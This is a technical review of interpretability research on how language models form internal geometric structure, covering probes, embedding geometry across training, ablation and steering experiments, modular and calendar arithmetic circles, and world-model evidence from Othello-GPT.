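Structure develops on a similar schedule in smaller models. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise 35 WordNet categories, such as animals, from the unembedding vectors of Pythia-160M. Over the model's training, the probes' median accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 87%. The probes could decode all 35 categories by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. Word frequency, length and similar properties did not explain the result.

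A model's hidden states can contain information before its output reflects it. At training step 512, a probe on the last hidden states of Pythia-6.9B predicted almost perfectly whether the next verb should be singular or plural, but the model's output was still at chance between the two forms because the difference between their unembedding vectors did not yet point in the right direction. In models with 31 million parameters, He and colleagues found that a higher learning rate for the unembedding vectors closed this kind of gap sooner and hardly changed the final performance. When an ability appears in the output therefore depends partly on that learning rate.

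### From single words to wider context

Word2vec learns the strongest co-occurrence patterns first. *Context Staircase* (Yao, Hang and Xu, 2026) describes a different progression in models that predict a target token from a sequence. The models' embeddings first reflect how each token relates to the target by itself, and later how it relates to the target in combination with other tokens.

They describe these relations with a series of probability distributions. For a word α, a target y and other context words β and β′, the series begins

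P(y | α), P(y, β | α), P(y, β, β′ | α)

One task is addition. In a simplified version with two digits from 0 to 9, if one digit is 3, the sum is equally likely to be any number from 3 to 12. If it is 4, the range is 4 to 13. These two distributions share nine of their ten values, while those for 3 and 8 share only five. Embeddings that reflect only these distributions, P(y | α), should therefore place the digits in numerical order. In the actual experiment, the number embeddings first formed an ordered line. Odd and even numbers separated later, which matched a distribution that includes more context.

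The size of the updates explains this. The part of an embedding's update that depends on other context words is multiplied by those words' embeddings. If these factors are around 0.01 at the start of training, each additional context word makes that part of the update about a hundred times smaller. This reduction disappears as the embeddings grow.

The argument requires unusually small starting weights. Yao and colleagues draw each starting weight at random with a standard deviation of d^(−γ), where d is the number of inputs, and assume γ is greater than ½. With 1,000 inputs, the standard deviation is 0.032 when γ is ½, a common choice, but only 0.004 when γ is 0.8. The explanation may therefore be less accurate for models with ordinary starting weights, although Yao and colleagues also extend their observations to training a real language model.

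These distributions, when computed from ordinary text, already contained numbers arranged in order, weekdays in a cycle and related nouns in clusters. This fits the evidence from word embeddings that such shapes come from simple statistics, and suggests that a transformer could learn them early.

### Structure that appears and then fades

Long contexts are a puzzle for this kind of explanation. Almost every long passage occurs only once in the training text, so the model sees only one next word for it. Two passages with similar meanings may be followed by different words, and then the targets contain no evidence that the passages are alike.

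The theory of neural collapse describes the end result of training when a network learns labeled data perfectly and all labels are equally common. The last hidden states of all examples with the same label become identical, and those of different labels become equally far apart, so the distances no longer reflect which labels are similar in meaning.

Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested what happens before training reaches that point. Their simplest artificial language has 800 examples and eight labels. Each example consists of a unique number, a shade such as "dark red" and a shape variant such as "small circle". The model has to predict a single token such as "red circle". The label tokens for "red circle" and "red square" are as unrelated as any other two labels.

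We can compute what each arrangement would look like. These are the cosine similarities to a red circle after subtracting the average vector, first if similarity depends only on the number of shared attributes, and then after complete collapse:

| | Shared attributes | Complete collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Another red circle | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| Blue circle | 0.2 | −0.14 |
| Blue square | −0.6 | −0.14 |

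Zhao and colleagues trained transformers with up to eight layers and 64 numbers per vector, and compared the Gram matrix of the last hidden states with both patterns. After about 30 passes through the data, the matrix strongly matched the pattern of shared attributes, with a correlation close to 1 in some models. By 10,000 passes this match had weakened, and the vectors had moved towards the collapsed arrangement. The largest models came closest to both patterns, so the early structure was not caused by a shortage of dimensions.

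The same rise and decline occurred in two more complicated languages. In one, the categories of the subject and verb determine the object. In the other, nested brackets determine which earlier word controls the answer. In the bracket language, models with 8 or 16 numbers per vector kept more of the shared structure than models with longer vectors.

A much simpler model without attention shows the same effect. It adds the vectors of the words in each example and scales the sum to length 1. "Dark red" appears with both red circles and red squares, so both labels influence its vector, and examples that contain it become more alike. Under certain assumptions, Zhao and colleagues prove that the first training step favours the shared attributes and that the best final solution is the collapsed one. Without the scaling, the shared structure remains.

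Ordinary language models probably don't reach the second stage. The models trained on artificial languages saw the same few hundred or few thousand examples up to 10,000 times, while ordinary models usually see most of their training text once. In ordinary text, short contexts also recur with different next words, which gives models direct evidence of similarity. The early peak in Pythia's grammatical structure looks similar, but it is in the embedding table, and the match with human similarity ratings did not fade in the same way. Even with the artificial languages, the shared structure could remain visible in earlier layers after it had weakened in the last one.

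### Smaller models and narrow cones

Hidden states can crowd into a narrow cone, which makes all their cosine similarities high. In *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that this crowding increases more with depth in smaller models. In the smallest GPT-2, the vectors for different tokens in a passage point in almost the same direction by the last layers. The crowding is less extreme in Qwen3-0.6B, and larger models such as GPT2-xl and Qwen3-32B show less of it.

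Liu and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of tokens in each layer, then computed the rank correlation between this average and layer number. The correlation measures how consistently crowding increases with depth, not how severe it is, so a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 could get the same score as a rise from 0.1 to 0.99. A simpler measure, the average similarity in the last few layers, showed the same trend less clearly.

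Larger models usually differ from smaller ones in many ways besides size, so Liu and colleagues also trained four models that differed only in the width of their MLPs. The wider ones again had less crowding. This is better evidence for an effect of size than the comparison of published models, although all four learned from only a billion tokens.

Training does not seem to cause the cone. In checkpoints of the seven-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, the tendency toward a cone was strongest before training and later reversed. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, did not reliably help. Liu and colleagues point out that distillation mainly constrains the small model's outputs, not the geometry of its hidden states.

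Their remedy adds a penalty to the training objective:

dispersion loss = log Σ exp(−θ_ij / (πτ))

Here θ_ij is the angle between the vectors of tokens i and j in the same passage, the sum runs over all pairs, and τ is a constant. If τ is 0.5, a pair of vectors pointing in the same direction contributes 1, a perpendicular pair 0.37 and an opposite pair 0.14. Reducing the penalty therefore spreads the vectors out.

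Adding this penalty throughout training raised the average score on ten benchmarks by 1.17 points, or 3.3% of the baseline score. Spreading the vectors can therefore help a little, but the gain is too small to confirm Liu and colleagues' hypothesis that the cone is a major reason why small models perform worse.

### Does better geometry mean a better model?

*On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that models with more widely spread hidden states tend to predict text better, across Llama, Qwen and other families. But models that predict better also differ in other ways, so the correlation does not show that the spread causes the better predictions.

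Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-style models for *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters outside their embedding tables and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. They also varied the batch size, the learning rate and the weight decay, a setting that continually shrinks the parameters.

Their main measure was the effective rank of the unembedding matrix, which indicates how many directions the matrix really uses. If p_k is the share of the k-th singular value in the total, then

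effective rank = exp(−Σ p_k log p_k)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is 1.18.

The best models often had a high effective rank, but effective rank did not predict performance well. Among models with 28 million parameters and nearly the same loss (prediction error), it varied from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. Larger batches consistently raised effective rank but did not always improve performance. Lower weight decay reduced it, with mixed effects on performance. Other geometric measures, including some for the last hidden states, did not predict performance reliably either. Models with a very low effective rank lost more accuracy when their parameters were stored less precisely, which was the clearest practical disadvantage of a very low rank.

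Pythia-14M becomes worse late in training as its effective rank drops sharply, and earlier researchers attributed the decline to the low rank. Kulkarni and colleagues trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except that its attention modules and MLPs work in sequence instead of in parallel. That model did not get worse, and it kept its effective rank. Another version, trained with less text and smaller batches, had a low effective rank but still did not get worse. Late decline is therefore not a general property of small models, and low rank alone does not explain it.

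### Is geometry organised for prediction only in larger models?

In *Scale Determines Whether Language Models Organize Representation Geometry for Prediction* (May 2026), Xu compared the distances between hidden states with the directions that the unembedding uses to score the next token. In seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the distances matched these directions better than they matched random directions. In the later layers, the match weakened during training in models with vectors of 1,024 numbers or fewer, even though their predictions kept improving, but it persisted in models with vectors of at least 2,048 numbers.

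Xu traced the loss of the match to a few dominant directions that had moved away from those the unembedding uses. Removing the dominant directions restored the match, so the smaller models still had the predictive structure. The size threshold comes from Pythia models, and the OLMo comparison above shows why a late change in small Pythia models needs testing in another model family.

Xu has since rewritten the paper under a new title, and the main text no longer makes the claim about size. The November version, *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026), reports an effect in all ten models tested, which range from 70 million to 8 billion parameters. Xu changed the last hidden state along the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least. Compared with a random change of the same length, this moved the token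 scores less overall but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average.

This is because these directions carry much of the difference between the most likely next tokens. After "She poured the milk into the", a small change in the scores of "cup" and "glass" can change which word the model predicts, while large changes in the scores of thousands of unlikely words hardly matter. The average depends heavily on a minority of texts, but the finding still limits what overall measures of geometry can show. Two models could have similar distances between their hidden states and still differ in the small directions that decide their predictions.

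### What carries over from small models to large ones

Several findings about training hold across a wide range of model sizes. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found the same sequence of three geometric phases in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo models from 1 to 7 billion. *The geometric anatomy of capability acquisition in transformers* (2026) reports that in tiny models trained on algorithmic tasks, effective rank drops early to a level that depends on the task but not on the model's size. For modular arithmetic, that level was about 2 in models from 405,000 to 85 million parameters.

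He and colleagues likewise found that the unembedding vectors of Pythia models with 160 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters reorganise between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest changes came 1% to 3% of the way through training, but they were not clearly distinguishable from chance.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, studied how Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B learn 12 properties, such as part of speech. They measured when the training signal's concentration on the directions that encode each property first peaked. This peak came before the fastest rise in decodability for 11 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger one. The order depends, however, on how the concentration is timed. The point at which half of the total concentration had accumulated came before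 the fastest rise in decodability for only four properties in each model.

Other details differ between models. He and colleagues broke the unembedding vectors down into features and tracked the features' strength through training. About a quarter of the features in Pythia-1B peaked early and then decayed, while nearly all those in Pythia-6.9B persisted and most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late. The share that peaked early in Pythia-1B fell to almost zero when He and colleagues left out checkpoints before step 256.

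Size can also matter less than other factors. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely the distances between tokens in a prompt resemble distances on a tree. Parameter count alone predicted this resemblance only weakly. The model family, the subject of the text and the layer mattered more, and some effects of size reversed from one subject to another. The amount of training text may matter too, as in the comparison of Llama-2 and Pythia on places.

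A small model is therefore better evidence for the order in which structure forms, or for a broad shape such as the circle of months, than for exact values of cosine similarity or effective rank. The evidence is stronger when the result has a known cause in the text and appears in at least two model families. The circle of months meets both conditions, since it follows from co-occurrence and appears in both word vectors and Gemma. The collapse in the artificial languages also has a clear cause, but depends on thousands of repetitions that ordinary training lacks.

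Fine detail is the least likely to carry over between models. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how pairs of models arrange the same pieces of web text. Agreement was about 0.53 for the overall geometry, 0.31 for the nearest 20% of items, and 0.10 for the nearest 0.5%. If a small model places French towns near one another, a larger one may well do the same, but a particular town could easily have a different nearest neighbour.

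## Testing whether the model uses the structure

A geometric pattern can appear in models of every size and still have no effect on their output, because training doesn't systematically remove information that the predictions don't need.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by making a property useless for the task. They trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the answer, and others on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then used a probe on each network to tell past from present tense in other sentences. They ran the same experiment on whether the subject was singular or plural.

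The table shows the probe's accuracy for one type of network, which averages its hidden states over the sentence. Guessing would get 50%.

| Property | Starting word vectors | Ordinary pairs | Property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | GloVe | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Tense | Random | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject number | GloVe | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5% | 69.1% |

The probe's accuracy was almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of that accuracy came from the GloVe vectors, which contained information about the property before the networks were trained on the task. But the probe also did better than guessing when the word vectors started out random.

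In a simpler test, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The insertion was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units kept less of this information, so small models may encode fewer properties that they don't use.

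### Removing a property

One kind of intervention removes the direction that a probe has found. If w is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new hidden state is

h′ = h − (h·w) w

For example, if h is (5, 5) and w is (0.6, 0.8), then h·w is 7 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6). The inner product of h′ and w is zero for this and every other input, so the original probe can no longer distinguish between inputs.

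Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, repeat this step until the property is no longer linearly decodable:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, and remove the directions it uses.
2. Train a new classifier on what remains and remove its directions too. Continue until the classifier does no better than always choosing the most common label.
3. Let the model make its predictions from the altered hidden states.
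4. Compare the damage with that from removing the same number of random directions.

They applied this to the last hidden states of BERT-base, which have 768 numbers each. BERT normally learns to fill in masked words, but here it could see each word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property removed |
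|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |

The test gives clear evidence that the model uses part of speech. Removing it lowered performance by 32 percentage points, compared with about 4 for removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is much harder to interpret because the test removed 738 of 768 directions, and removing that many destroys almost all the information, whichever directions they are.

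If removing a property's directions changes the output, the output depends on those directions, but they may also contain other information that correlates with the property. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output step. Accuracy recovered fully for part of speech but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had also removed other information. It can also help to compare the damage across types of word. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removing part of speech cut its accuracy on determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. We would expect this if the removal had mainly affected grammar.

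The start of a phrase is easy to decode, but removing this information did no harm. This shows only that the output step does not need it in linear form. The model may have used it earlier, and removing it from some middle layers slightly lowered accuracy when the word was hidden.

A model can also come to rely more on a structure without that structure becoming easier to decode. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters a random walk on a grid whose points were named after fruits. The models then had to name the fruit two steps to the right of a given fruit. Adding worked examples from other grids hardly changed how well a probe could decode the grid, but the models answered better. With the examples, repeatedly removing the decoded grid also did more damage,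 relative to removing random directions, than it did without them.

### Why removing one direction is not enough

Many studies remove only the single direction that their probe found. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that this cannot show whether a model needs a property, because the property usually survives the removal. Suppose a hidden state stores a yes-or-no value y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first entry. Removing that entry leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can recover y perfectly. The model's performance collapses if it reads the first entry and does not change if it reads the second. Either way, y is still in the hidden state, so the experiment has not tested what the model does without it.

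A collapse is still informative, since it shows that the model reads that particular copy.

Jiang trained small models on three tasks. In the parity task, the model reads a string of zeros and ones and reports at each position whether the number of ones so far is odd. In the second task, each token reorders three objects, and the model reports which of the six possible orders they are now in. In the third, it reports how many brackets are open. The models had four layers and 128 numbers per hidden state, and the transformers had about 830,000 parameters. Jiang also tested four recurrent architectures, including Mamba, a recent alternative to the transformer.

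After Jiang removed one direction, a new probe was within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as in amnesic probing. The table shows the results for transformers, where the loss is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that disappeared.

| Task | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
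| Parity | 96 (average) | 95% | 0.1% |
| Reordering | 96 (average) | 97% | 4% |
| Bracket depth | 32 | 83% | 4% |
| Bracket depth | 100 | 93% | 59% |

Removing one direction had reduced performance on parity and reordering by at most 4.9% in any architecture. That result alone would have suggested that the models hardly used these properties, but the full removal leads to the opposite conclusion.

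The reversal is less surprising than it looks for parity and reordering, because the property Jiang removed was also the answer the model had to give. Jiang removed it from the transformer's last layer, leaving only the output step, which works much like a linear probe. Removing everything a linear probe could find was therefore almost bound to ruin the answers. Bracket depth is a better test because Jiang removed it from the first layer, so the other three layers could still have compensated.

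One Mamba run on parity was an exception. Removing 23 directions reduced a new probe's accuracy to 51%, where guessing gets 50%, but did not hurt the model's performance. The model must have kept the property in a form that linear probes could not find, or got the answer some other way.

The method is harder to apply to larger models, which store the same information in more directions. In a version of Pythia-160M that Jiang had trained further on parity, removing 256 directions eliminated 71% of the above-chance accuracy, compared with 2% for random ones. But in most of the tests on pretrained models, a new probe could still detect some of the property after the removal. The probe for bracket depth did best in the last of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, while removing one direction did the most damage four layers earlier.

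Researchers can easily check a removal by fitting one more probe. If the new probe still recovers the property, unchanged performance does not show whether the model needs it. This applies to the removal of depth from the bracket transformers described at the start, so the evidence from their attention patterns is more convincing.

### Moving along a direction

Removal can show only that a model gets worse. Changing a property's value is more specific because it predicts what the new output should be. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) makes this distinction between deleting information and modifying it. The simplest method, called steering, adds a multiple of a direction v to the hidden state:

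h′ = h + αv

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, tested whether the three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 represents space. From sentences such as "The cup is above the table", they extracted directions for six spatial relations. They then asked the model where the object was and added one of these directions at the last token before its answer. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials for "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and 5 for "behind".

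These results show that the directions can change the answer, but not that the model uses them to represent space. A direction applied at the last token could simply make the word "above" more likely. It would be more convincing to change the hidden state at the word "cup" in an earlier layer, then ask a question whose answer doesn't contain "above", such as which object would get wet first in the rain.

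A large enough shift in any direction will change the model's output, so steering experiments also need a comparison with random directions of the same length. The main results of Tehenan and colleagues do not include one. Checking the model's performance on unrelated text can show whether steering has caused general damage.

If steering has no effect, the vector may have been too short, or the researcher may have added it at the wrong layer or token. The direction may also be wrong, even if a probe can decode the property from it, as in Emneby and colleagues' four-layer transformer.

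### Swapping hidden states

A researcher can also run the model on two inputs and copy a hidden state from one run into the other. This avoids having to choose a length for the change, and the copied values come from a real input. But a whole hidden state contains many properties. To swap only one, the researcher first finds a small set of directions that seems to hold it. If the columns of R are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions, the new hidden state is

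h′ = h_original + R(Rᵀh_other − Rᵀh_original)

For example, suppose the original question is "two months after April" and the other is "six months after October". If the chosen directions hold the starting month, the swap should change the answer from June to December, which is two months after October. If the answer changes to April instead, which is six months after October, the swap has also transferred the number of months.

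A successful swap shows that the swapped part of the hidden state is enough to set the value that later layers use, but not that any single direction within it is necessary. Jiang found that swapping one late hidden state in a 130-million-parameter Mamba model restored 97.5% of the difference between the correct and corrupted outputs on parity, although removing single directions from that layer did not reduce performance.

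If a swap fails, the model may have already copied the information to another token, or it may hold a second copy in the same hidden state. Swaps also need controls. Copying from an input with the same starting month should leave the answer unchanged, and so should swapping the same number of random directions. Training R to make the swap succeed adds another risk. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which such swaps changed the output as predicted, but through a normally inactive pathway.

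### Addition as rotation

Interventions are easier to interpret when there is a precise theory of how the model does the calculation. The best-known example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so with twelve numbers, 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues reported in 2023 that a small one-layer transformer trained only on such sums places the numbers on circles and adds them by rotation. Engels and colleagues call this the "clock" algorithm.

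With twelve numbers, each step is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Their coordinates are

9: (cos 270°, sin 270°) = (0, −1)

5: (cos 150°, sin 150°) = (−0.87, 0.5)

The formulas for the sum of two angles give the coordinates of the answer:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

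The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, which is the position of 2. The model doesn't have to subtract 12, because going once round the circle leads back to the same point. But it must multiply coordinates of the two inputs. A weighted sum can't do this, so the nonlinear parts of the transformer must supply the products.

To choose an answer, the model can score each candidate by the cosine of its angle from the computed point. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but 1 and 3 are only 30 degrees away and score 0.87, so a small error could change the result. On a second circle, where each step is 150 degrees, 2 still scores 1 but 1 and 3 score −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the right answer and 0 for 1 and 3. The next-highest total is 1, for 0 and 4, so the margin grows from 0.13 to 1.

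If this theory is right, rotating one input by 30 degrees on the first circle and 150 on the second should raise the answer by one, and removing the second circle should make errors between neighbours more likely. But the circles alone do not show which algorithm the model uses. Engels and colleagues mention a different one, the "pizza" algorithm, which other researchers found in small models with the same kind of circles.

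### Changing the day on the weekday circle

Engels and colleagues tested whether pretrained models use circles in similar calculations. They used questions such as "Two days from Monday is", which GPT-2 small had failed. Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of the 144 month questions, while Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143.

They reduced the hidden states at the day's name to five principal components and fitted a linear probe that placed day number α at

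(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

Then they replaced the day's position on this circle with another day's and set the rest of the hidden state to its average over all the questions, so the hidden state contained no information about the day except its position on the circle.

In the early layers, this moved the models' answers towards those for the new day almost as much as swapping the whole hidden state did. It usually worked better than swapping all five components. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token. Engels and colleagues also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the model's preferred answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

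The circle found earlier with a sparse autoencoder, without using the order of the days, worked nearly as well. In layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the new answer's score to an average of 2.01 above the original answer's, compared with 2.58 for the fitted circle.

These experiments are good evidence that the two models can read the day or month from the circle. They do not show how the models add, because a later layer could identify the day from its angle and then use any method to add. They also provide little evidence about smaller models. GPT-2 small cannot answer the questions, but it may still use its circles for something else.

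The points between two days do not seem to mean anything either. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" moves Monday slightly towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", caused shifts of similar size.

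They then steered the model on sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving Wednesday up to halfway towards the next or previous day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, about as much as moving it in a random direction. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle that separates early from late times made the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later. This positive control makes the negative result for the circle convincing, because it shows that a change of this length can affect the prediction.

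Small changes near a day's position on the circle had less effect on later layers than small changes between days. The circle therefore had seven stable regions, one around each day. Such regions also appeared in Mistral 7B and, less uniformly, in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. The result may not apply to years or places, since days are separate categories to begin with.

### Llama adds months in base 10

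Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B works out "six months after August" by treating August as 8, computing 6 + 8 = 14, and then converting 14 to February. A model that added months by rotating around a circle of twelve would go directly from August to February.

Their main evidence comes from swapping activations along small sets of directions at the last token around layer 18, where the model combines its two inputs. They copied the sum from "6+8=" into an unrelated question about months, and the model tended to answer "February". Such swaps worked at least 40% of the time for months, weekdays and hours. For months, they worked about as often as the model answers ordinary questions correctly.

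The reverse swap distinguishes the two theories more clearly. On a circle of twelve, 3 and 15 are the same point, because both correspond to March. When Feucht and colleagues copied the result of a month question into an addition problem, the model's answers distinguished 3 from 15. It gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and it never answered with a month. The model must therefore have computed the sum before converting it to a month. It often had the right sum even when its answer to the month question was wrong.

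The circle of months also appeared too late to fit this theory. Probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, although the model had already combined the inputs at layer 18.

The account still involves rotation, but the sums have positions on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. On the circle with period 10, 6 is at 216 degrees and 8 is at 288. Adding these angles gives 504 degrees, or 144 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for these circles on ordinary addition and used them to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked only after they made the circles ten times their normal size, so these features may not determine the answer by themselves.

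They also traced the calculation to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the total. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP cut it only to 86%.

These findings are compatible with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the name of the month, before the addition. Feucht and colleagues found circles there too. The circle may represent the starting month, and the model may then use a general method for adding numbers. However, the studies used different models, and Feucht and colleagues tested only questions that count forwards. They also did not work out how Llama converts 14 into February.

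## When learned structure amounts to a world model

Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B can identify a month from its position on a circle, but few people would call that circle a model of the world. What more a world model requires depends partly on how the term is defined. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) lists several things researchers have called world models, including simulators, programs that predict the next observation, and the knowledge implicit in a large generative model. It distinguishes predictors, which specify what is likely to happen next, from representations, which turn raw observations into useful variables, and causal models, which specify mechanisms and can therefore show what an intervention would do. By these definitions, a map of cities in a model's hidden states is at most a representation.

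Claims that a model has learned a world model are hard to test on ordinary text, because nobody can fully describe everything that shaped the text. Researchers instead train small transformers on board games, street maps and simulated orbits, where they know exactly what produced the data.

### What the definitions require

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera. Its network contains a world model if a simple function can read a simplified state of the room, such as the robot's position on a floor plan, from the hidden states. In symbols,

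g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

Here w is the world, α is the process that turns it into data (the camera), f is the network up to some layer, g is the simple function and φ is the simplification (from room to floor plan). The two sides only need to match approximately.

For a map of places, φ gives the latitude and longitude and g is a linear probe, so this basic definition asks for little more than decodability. Three further conditions exclude trivial cases:

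| Condition | Requirement | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function can read the state from the input | Structure that the data already contain |
| Emergent | No equally simple function can read the state from the output | Structure that the training task asks for directly |
| Causal | Some aspect of the output depends on the state in a predictable way | Information that the network never uses |

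A world model is also "causally complete" if it determines the whole output, and "local" if it works only for some inputs.

The "learned" condition matters most for embeddings. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that co-occurrence statistics already contain a rough linear model of geography, so it would take more work to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps are learned in this sense. Comparing the maps with a static baseline is one way to test this. The circle of months in word2vec fails the condition if we treat the table of excess co-occurrence as the input, because each coordinate of a month is an eigenvector's score, which is a weighted sum of the entries in that month's row of the table.

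The condition is harder to apply to a transformer, whose input is a sequence of tokens. If each month has its own token, a weighted sum over tokens can place each month anywhere, so a linear function from the input to the circle always exists. The comparison is informative only if the researcher tests the function on items left out of the fitting or includes a random control like Hewitt and Liang's.

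*Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) sets a higher standard, requiring an internal state that summarises more than the current observation, changes in a way that helps to predict the future, and reflects the consequences of actions. This excludes static representations, so no arrangement of word vectors would qualify, even one that forms an accurate map.

Other definitions are based only on the network's behaviour. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg object that a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board from a lookup table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game.

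### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can therefore change colour many times during a game.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. It has eight layers and 512 numbers per vector. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. The input doesn't indicate that there is a board or which squares are neighbours. One version was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, and another on about 112,000 championship games.

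After training on random games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% after training on championship games and 93.29% before training. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another model without any of the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time.

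They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The best linear probe was wrong for 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. Using a small neural network as the probe lowered the error to 1.7%, while the error on the untrained network stayed above 25%.

One test of whether the model uses the board adjusted its hidden states until the nonlinear probe indicated a different disc on one square. The test then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the altered board and counted the mistakes. The model averaged 0.12 mistakes per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For boards that no legal game can reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06, a result that a memorised list of games could not produce.

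In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that a linear probe does far better if it has to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, instead of black from white. This makes sense because the rules are the same for both players. Their probe was right for up to 99.6% of squares. It also made a simpler intervention possible. Adding one direction to the hidden states changed the owner of a disc and left an average of 0.10 mistakes, while adding another "erased" a disc and left 0.02.

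They also found part of the mechanism. Some attention modules collect only the current player's moves and others only the opponent's. After the first attention step, a probe could distinguish empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy.

There is a good case that Othello-GPT has a world model by most of these definitions. A weighted sum of the moves can determine which squares have discs but not who owns each disc, so the model has learned the board. It outputs only moves, and the interventions show that its representation of the board affects them. That representation also changes with every move, as the stricter definition requires.

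The board representation does not fully account for the model's predictions, however. From about the middle of the game, the model sometimes has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than a probe can read the whole board correctly. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough when few squares are empty. Changing this representation still changed the model's predictions late in the game (0.112 mistakes against 1.988), so the model probably combines several methods. Accuracy per square also overstates how often the whole board is correct. If mistakes were independent, 99.6% accuracy on each of 64 squares would give a perfect board only 77% of the time.

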